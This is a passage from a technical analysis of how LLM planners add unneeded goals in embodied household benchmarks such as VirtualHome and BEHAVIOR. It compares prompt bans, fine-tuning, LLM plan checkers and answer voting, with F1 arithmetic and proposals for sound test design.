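An F1 score does limit how much over-prescription there can have been. For a given F1, precision is lowest when recall is 100%, so

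precision ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

On VirtualHome, at least 47.6% of SingaX's goals, at least 40.7% of Re2 Agent's and at least 31.8% of CtrlAct's must have been correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest precision of the five 2024 models whose precision appears earlier, at 33.6%. SingaX can have produced at most 1.1 false positives per reference goal and Re2 Agent at most 1.5, compared with about 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

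So these two systems over-prescribed less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, although on a different test set. They may not have over-prescribed less than the zero-shot baseline, because its F1 could also come from a short list that missed many required goals. In that case, the teams might have improved on it mainly by finding more of those goals.

### When deleting goals raises F1

A ban can raise F1 even if it deletes goals that the task requires. Suppose a model lists *P* goals, of which *T* are correct, and the reference contains *R*. Then F1 = 2*T* / (*P* + *R*). If a ban removes *k* goals, *c* of them correct, the new score is

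2(*T* − *c*) / (*P* + *R* − *k*)

This is higher than the old score when (*T* − *c*)(*P* + *R*) > *T*(*P* + *R* − *k*), which simplifies to

*c* / *k* < *T* / (*P* + *R*) = F1 / 2

In words, deletion helps when the share of correct goals among those removed is less than half the current F1.

Deleting goals raises F1 only if the share of correct goals among those removed is below half of F1. Random deletion doesn't help, because that share would tend to equal the model's precision, which is always more than half of F1 if the model has found any correct goals. A ban has to remove wrong goals more often than correct ones, but it doesn't have to be very selective.

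A prompt that forbade action goals altogether would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 on VirtualHome, even though it would also have removed every required action the model had found. The model's F1 in 2024 was 33.1%, so removing any group of goals that was less than 16.5% correct would improve it, and its action goals were 14.0% correct. The table compares this crude ban with two more careful ones.

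| Action goals removed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Required actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 69.6% | 33.1% | 160 of 162 |
| All (about 1,140) | 27.9% | 49.6% | 35.7% | 0 of 162 |
| About 250 wrong ones | 24.0% | 69.6% | 35.7% | 160 of 162 |
| All the wrong ones (about 980) | 35.1% | 69.6% | 46.7% | 160 of 162 |

The second and third rows have the same F1, but a user would get very different results. In the second row, a robot asked to pet the cat has no goal that involves touching it. In the third, it keeps the right goal and has somewhat fewer pointless ones. Someone who saw only a rise from 33.1% to 35.7% could not tell which of these had happened.

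The threshold also depends on the model's existing F1. On BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o had an F1 of about 79%, so deleting a group of goals would have raised it only if fewer than 40% of them were correct. GPT-4o listed too many state goals, but about 67% of them were correct, so a ban on all state goals would have lowered its score.

Teams that tune a prompt to raise F1 therefore have some reason to keep doubtful goals. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues use to weigh extra tool calls, an F1 of 33.1% corresponds to treating an omission as about five times as bad as an addition. At SingaX's F1 of 64.5%, the ratio is about two to one, so a goal with a one-in-three chance of being correct is still just worth listing. A household might weigh these errors quite differently, especially if an extra goal leaves the freezer open all night.

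### How to test a ban properly

A sound test would give one model the same tasks with and without the ban and change nothing else. The scene descriptions, worked example and answer form would stay the same. The model would answer once per run, with no retries and no second model to choose among the answers, since these could remove extra goals by themselves. Four versions of the prompt would be enough to separate the main explanations:

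| Version | Line added to the original prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Shows how much the model adds without the ban |
| Ban | "Do not list states, relations or actions that are only steps towards the goal." | Tests the prohibition |
| Positive | "List only what must be true at the end and any action the user specifically wants performed." | Tests whether the negative wording matters |
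| Neutral | A reminder of similar length about the output format | Shows what any added line does |

The positive version mentions actions so that it still allows goals such as touching the cat. Otherwise, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of positive wording from the effect of a stricter rule.

Researchers should test several phrasings of each version except the original. The SingaX search improved scores by 4–5% just by choosing among variants of a prompt, so testing only one phrasing of each version could make the ban look better or worse than it is. Researchers should average the results across phrasings, because picking the best one afterwards favors whichever version has more phrasings.

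#### What to count

Researchers should report correct, extra and missing goals separately for states, relations and actions. A useful ban would reduce the number of extra goals per reference goal and leave recall roughly unchanged. Researchers should decide beforehand how much recall they would accept losing, since almost any ban will remove a few required goals. They should also report recall for action goals on its own, because the 2024 VirtualHome data has only 162 of them and losing them can have little effect on total recall.

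A ban may only move some extra goals from one list to another, for example if the model lists the open freezer as an action instead of a state. The total number of false positives would not change, but a table of state goals alone would show an improvement. Researchers should also record how many entries the benchmark's filter removes. If a ban led a model to replace valid extra goals with invented ones, the filter would remove the invented ones and precision would appear to rise.

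For action sequences, the additional-step rate misses most detours, so a test should count the actions that can be deleted from a successful plan without making the plan fail. It should also report missing steps, because a model told to avoid unneeded actions might skip necessary ones too, such as opening the cabinet door.

#### Repeated runs and related tasks

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. Lei and Liang trained and sampled their goal-interpretation system with a single random seed, so they make no claim about statistical significance. A prompt test is much cheaper to repeat than training. SingaX spent $3.75 on its development phase with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Even if each run cost that much, ten runs of each of the four versions would cost about $150.

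The VirtualHome instructions fall into only 26 kinds, with similar goals within each kind, and more runs do not make up for this lack of variety. If a ban removes an unneeded goal from one "Drink" instruction, it will probably do so for the others too, so counting these as independent successes would overstate the certainty of the result. The margin of error should instead be based on the variation between kinds of task. One way to estimate it is to repeatedly draw 26 kinds at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time.

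#### Tasks the prompt writer has not seen

The person who writes the ban should not have seen the test tasks or the model's mistakes on them. Otherwise the prompt may indirectly include answers, as a template for a common task easily can. The competition's hidden test set reduced this risk by including six newly annotated scenarios, but the published scores don't show whether the rules worked as well on those as on familiar ones.

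Lei and Liang show how to divide the public data. They kept whole kinds of task together, using 21 for training and five for evaluation, so that no task name or exact goal appeared on both sides. Their evaluation set has 68 instructions:

- Drink: 23
- Listen to music: 19
- Wash dishes with dishwasher: 13
- Wash dishes by hand: 10
- Change TV channel: 3

They also looked at these 68 repeatedly while developing the system, so they call the set a diagnostic rather than an untouched test. Prompt writers face the same problem, since each look at the errors can suggest another rule.

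This split is weak for testing a ban because drinking and listening to music make up 42 of the 68 instructions, so the result would depend heavily on two kinds of task. It would be better to divide the 26 kinds of task into five groups. The prompt writer, who could be a language model as in the SingaX method, would see the errors on four groups and write a ban, and the researchers would test it on the fifth. They would do this five times, holding out a different group each time.

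Some extra goals would probably appear however the prompt is worded, and people should review each one. Niu and colleagues found that some of their remaining BEHAVIOR errors came from tasks with one specific reference answer, which they could not match without tailoring the prompt to individual problems. If human raters also think such a goal belongs to the task, the reference goals are at fault, and a stricter ban would only make the model leave out something people want.

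## Do training and checking remove extra goals better than prompts do?

Training has produced the best goal-interpretation scores, but it beat prompt rules by a wide margin only on BEHAVIOR, where strong models already add few extra goals. On VirtualHome, the best trained system was less than a point ahead of the best prompt-based one. There is weaker evidence for having a second model check the plan or for voting among several answers. Researchers have not yet tested all of these methods on the same model and tasks and counted the extra goals.

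### Training on corrected answers

Pradeep and Sreekala, in *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*, describe how their team, AxisTilted2, won the 2025 competition. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models, meaning that they trained existing models further on examples of the tasks. Bao and colleagues describe how the team made the examples:

1. A large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, drafted an answer.
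2. The benchmark's evaluator scored the draft.
3. If there were errors, the team added the error log to the prompt and the model tried again, for up to eight rounds.
4. The corrected answers became training data.

The evaluator scores goals against the reference list, so the loop passes the annotators' decisions to the model that drafts the answers, and fine-tuning then passes them to Qwen3.

The team's final F1 for goal interpretation was 99.6% on BEHAVIOR and 65.4% on VirtualHome. SingaX, the best of the teams that relied on prompts, scored 86.2% and 64.5%. An F1 of 99.6% is possible only with fewer than one false positive per 100 reference goals, so the trained system had almost eliminated over-prescription on BEHAVIOR. On VirtualHome, the trained system could have produced up to 106 false positives per 100 reference goals, and SingaX up to 110.

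The BEHAVIOR result may partly reflect memorization, because a model trained on the public tasks could have learned the answers if the final test reused them. Every success rate for BEHAVIOR in the final results is a whole percentage, which suggests that the test had 100 tasks, as many as the public set. Bao and colleagues describe the final test as hidden, but the average plan length they give for it is the one for VirtualHome, so the description may not apply to BEHAVIOR.

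Pradeep and Sreekala found that training one model on goals, subgoals and action sequences together helped with VirtualHome goals, possibly because this showed the model which items belong in which list. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers instead of showing it correct ones, was unstable and worked less well than fine-tuning.

### Restraint or the annotators' habits?

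A model could score well because it has learned to leave out whatever a task does not require, or because it has learned what these annotators tend to write. Testing it on kinds of task it was not trained on helps to distinguish the two. Lei and Liang trained Qwen2.5-7B on 274 VirtualHome instructions and tested it on the 68 instructions from five held-out kinds of task. The table gives the F1 scores.

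| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | All goals | State goals | Relation goals | Action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 32.8% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| Untrained, with hints in the prompt | 19.9% | 23.7% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 71.6% | 88.0% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained to rank its own answers | 73.6% | 88.7% | 64.2% | 65.3% |

This is the closest available comparison of prompting and training, since the model and the tasks are the same. Training helped a great deal, and the hints made results worse. But the hints described possible object states and rules about relations and did not forbid extra goals, so the result is weak evidence about how well a ban would have worked.

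The model could have improved by learning the annotators' habits, since the training and test goals belong to the same dataset. It can't have memorized the answers, because no exact goal appears in both sets. In a prompt published by Xu and colleagues, the goal for "Wash clothes" requires the soap to be on the washing machine. The reference goal for washing dishes with a dishwasher similarly requires the dish soap to be on the dishwasher. "Wash clothes" is not one of the five held-out kinds, so the model probably trained on it and could have learned to include soap whenever a machine washes something.

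In the same two goals, the washing machine must be plugged in, but the dishwasher need not be. A model with good judgement about what a task requires would have no obvious reason to treat them differently, so it would lose a point on one of them.

Lei and Liang describe fine-tuning as teaching the benchmark's convention, including which goals to write and when to stop. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times as large, scored only 29.3% on the full set of 342 instructions, so model size doesn't seem to substitute for learning the convention. A better test of restraint would use goals written by different annotators, or ask people whether they want the goals that the trained model still adds.

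Training can also make a model leave out too much. Lei and Liang sampled nine answers to one dishwasher instruction from a fine-tuned model and got three distinct goal lists. None contained an extra goal. One matched the reference, one left out only the soap, and one left out both the soap and the cup. The model's default answer was the one that left out only the soap.

### A second model as checker

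Checking leaves the planning model unchanged and has another model review its plan. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset in which people operated a simulated household robot. The episodes cover 15 tasks and contain 1,408 actions, some of them unnecessary or mistaken.

One model, the judge, receives the goal and the list of actions, explains what each action is for, and flags any that should be removed and any that are missing. A planner model then revises the list, and the judge reviews it again. The process stops when the judge flags nothing more or after five rounds. About 62% of the sequences needed no further changes after one round, and 96.5% needed none after three.

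Human annotators decided which actions were errors. The table converts the judges' recall and precision into errors caught and false alarms per 100 real errors. In the repeated runs shown, the same model served as both judge and planner.

| Judge | Caught, one pass | False alarms, one pass | Caught, repeated | False alarms, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80 | 6 | 88 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
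| Gemini 2.5 | 74 | 8 | 89 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 | 13 | 75 | 9 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 22 | 9 | – | – |

Repetition helped Gemini 2.5 a great deal but did not help DeepSeek-R1. It can also make a judge less reliable. When o4-mini judged and DeepSeek-R1 revised, recall reached 90%, the highest of any pair, but one in five of the judge's flags was wrong.

A checker like this can catch detours that the benchmark's test for additional steps misses. In one cooking task, for example, a judge flagged the operator picking up a remote control. The judges were worse at detecting inefficiency over long stretches, such as picking up an object early and using it much later.

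The judges sometimes flagged necessary steps, including preparation, as redundant. In a table-setting task, a judge flagged the operator for picking up a second plate and placing it on the table. The log called both plates "Plate", so a judge that saw only the text had little evidence that they were different. Numbering the objects, as the Embodied Agent Interface does, would probably prevent this mistake.

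Hariharan and colleagues scored the flags and revisions by hand. Their scores don't measure how often a wrong deletion would have stopped the robot from finishing the task. The scores also combine unnecessary and missing actions, so recall for unnecessary actions alone could be higher or lower than the combined figure.

Two larger problems limit how far these results apply to over-prescription. First, people produced the errors in TEACh, so the judges were not tested on the mistakes that language models make. Second, a model that associates a cold drink with an open freezer may well approve that goal in another model's plan. Using a different model as the judge would probably solve this only partly, because Zhang and colleagues found that different models tend to add the same unneeded tool calls.

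The judges also had a goal to measure each action against, but in goal interpretation the goal itself is in doubt. If open(freezer) is listed as a final goal, a plan checker should approve the step that opens the freezer and flag any later step that shuts it. Catching the extra goal would have to involve an earlier check of whether the user needs each goal to be true at the end. Re2 Agent had a correction stage for goals, but its separate effect is unknown.

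AxisTilted2 trained a checker by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on prompts, candidate answers and the official evaluator's feedback, so that it could produce similar feedback when no reference was available. The checker raised success on VirtualHome subgoals by about 1.5%. Ignoring errors the checker flagged when the team's best fine-tuned planner agreed with the original answer added another 0.2%. These gains in success rate don't show whether the checker removed any unneeded subgoals.

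### Voting among several answers

If a model lists an unneeded goal in only some of its answers to a prompt, a vote across the answers can remove it. There are two ways to count the votes, and they can produce different lists of goals.

Suppose a model answers the dishwasher instruction five times. It always gets the plate and the cup right, and the table shows what else it lists. Answers 1 and 2 are identical, and the other three all differ.

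| Goal | In the reference? | Answers that include it | Kept by a vote on whole answers | Kept by a vote on each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher closed and on | Yes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Dishwasher plugged in | No | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent next to dishwasher | No | 1, 2 | Yes | No |
| Agent facing dishwasher | No | 4 | No | No |
| Soap in dishwasher | Yes | 5 | No | No |

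Voting on whole answers returns the most common list unchanged, here the one in answers 1 and 2. Voting on each goal keeps the goals that appear in at least three of the five answers. This removes one more unrequested goal, but neither method can remove the plug, because the model lists it every time. Both methods also drop the soap, which the task requires.

For a vote on each goal, the probability that a goal survives depends on how often the model lists it. If the model includes a goal in any one answer with probability *q*, and the goal must appear in at least *k* of *N* answers, then

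P(kept) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *N*.

| How often the model lists the goal | Kept if in 3 of 5 answers | Kept if in all 4 of 4 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 94% | 41% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote therefore makes a frequent addition even more frequent. Requiring all four answers to agree removes more additions, but it would also delete most of the required goals that appear in only 80% of the model's answers. Voting removes goals that the model lists inconsistently, whether or not the task requires them.

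#### Voting on whole answers

Xu and colleagues' method, structured self-consistency, takes five answers, discards any with an invalid format or vocabulary, and returns the most common one. Answers that list the same goals in a different order count as identical. If all five answers differ, they tie with one vote each, and the method has no rule that favors the shortest.

Voting appears to have raised Qwen2.5-7B's precision slightly, from 16.1% to 17.9%, although their overall results show a fall from 49.2%. Precision and recall seem to have been swapped in three of the four pairs of overall figures, including Qwen's pair without voting. A swap would explain why that pair does not match the breakdown by goal type, where the combined scores give a precision of about 16% and a recall of about 49%, the reverse of the published figures.

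The next table uses the breakdown for each type of goal and the corrected overall figures.

| Model | Goal type | False positives per reference goal, one answer | With voting | Recall, one answer | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | State | 1.6 | 2.0 | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Relation | 1.2 | 1.6 | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Action | 7.3 | 4.7 | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 2.6 | 2.4 | 49.2% | 51.3% |
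| OpenPangu-7B | State | 1.1 | 1.3 | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| OpenPangu-7B | Relation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 13.0% | 28.9% |
| OpenPangu-7B | Action | 4.3 | 3.4 | 46.7% | 99.4% |
| OpenPangu-7B | All | 1.5 | 1.6 | 30.1% | 53.9% |

Voting removed about a third of Qwen's extra action goals and a fifth of OpenPangu's. Extra states and relations became more common in both models, so the total number of extra goals hardly changed. OpenPangu's F1 rose from 21.4% to 34.3% because it produced many more of the required goals, even though its false positives also increased slightly.

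Even these changes may not be due to voting alone. Xu and colleagues write that their method leaves the prompts unchanged, but elsewhere they credit the gains in goal interpretation to new prompts and voting together. Their prompt limits the model to fewer than three action goals. With voting, Qwen still averaged about 2.6 action goals per instruction, so it must often have broken the limit.

#### Voting on each goal

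Pradeep and Sreekala used a vote that kept each goal appearing in at least *k* of four answers, and they tried different values of *k* for states, relations and actions. With a stricter threshold for states, the F1 of GPT-5-mini on VirtualHome goals rose from 50.9% to 55.3%. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, voting raised F1 only from 65.2% to 65.4%, probably because the model's remaining mistakes recurred across answers and a vote can't remove those.

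The results include only F1, so GPT-5-mini's gain could have come with some lost goals. Trying several thresholds and reporting a good one also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

Lei and Liang's ranking method also chooses among whole answers, but it uses the model's own probabilities. It averages the log-probability over the length of the answer. Without averaging, longer lists would tend to score worse because they contain more text, and the method would favor short answers even when they omitted required goals.

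Their analysis also shows the limits of selecting among sampled answers. An earlier version of the ranker got the relation goals wrong for 30 of the 68 instructions. In 11 of these cases, none of the sampled answers had better relation goals, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. If the system had always picked the best available answer, its overall F1 would have been 82.3% instead of 72.6%.

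### Cost and risk

The methods differ in what they need beforehand and in how much work they add to each task.

| Method | Model calls per task | Labelled data | How it can lose required goals or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | 1 | None to write the rule, some to tune it | The model applies the rule too broadly |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | Hundreds of annotated tasks | The model learns to stop too early |
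| Checking, up to five rounds | 2 to 11 | None for an untrained checker | False alarms delete necessary items |
| Voting | 4 or 5 in these tests | None, except to choose a threshold | Correct goals appear in too few answers |

A prompt rule is the easiest to try, but the most successful prompts in the competition still relied on labelled data, because SingaX based its rules on error logs that depended on the reference answers. Fine-tuning takes more resources at the start, but the model can be small and needs only one call. AxisTilted2 trained its 32-billion-parameter models on two Nvidia H100 chips and used models as small as 0.6 billion parameters for BEHAVIOR.

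AxisTilted2's experiments come closest to comparing voting, training and prompting on VirtualHome goals. The small model Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned and without voting, scored about 10 points higher than GPT-5-mini with voting. But the team didn't fine-tune GPT-5-mini or report Qwen3-4B's score before training, so the effect of training can't be separated from the difference between the models.

Prompting the model to solve the task in ordinary language first and then restate its solution as a formal goal gained about 6%, slightly more than voting did. The gain fits Li and colleagues' idea that reasoning steps end up in the goal list. However, this procedure doesn't forbid extra goals, and the team reports no precision or recall for it.
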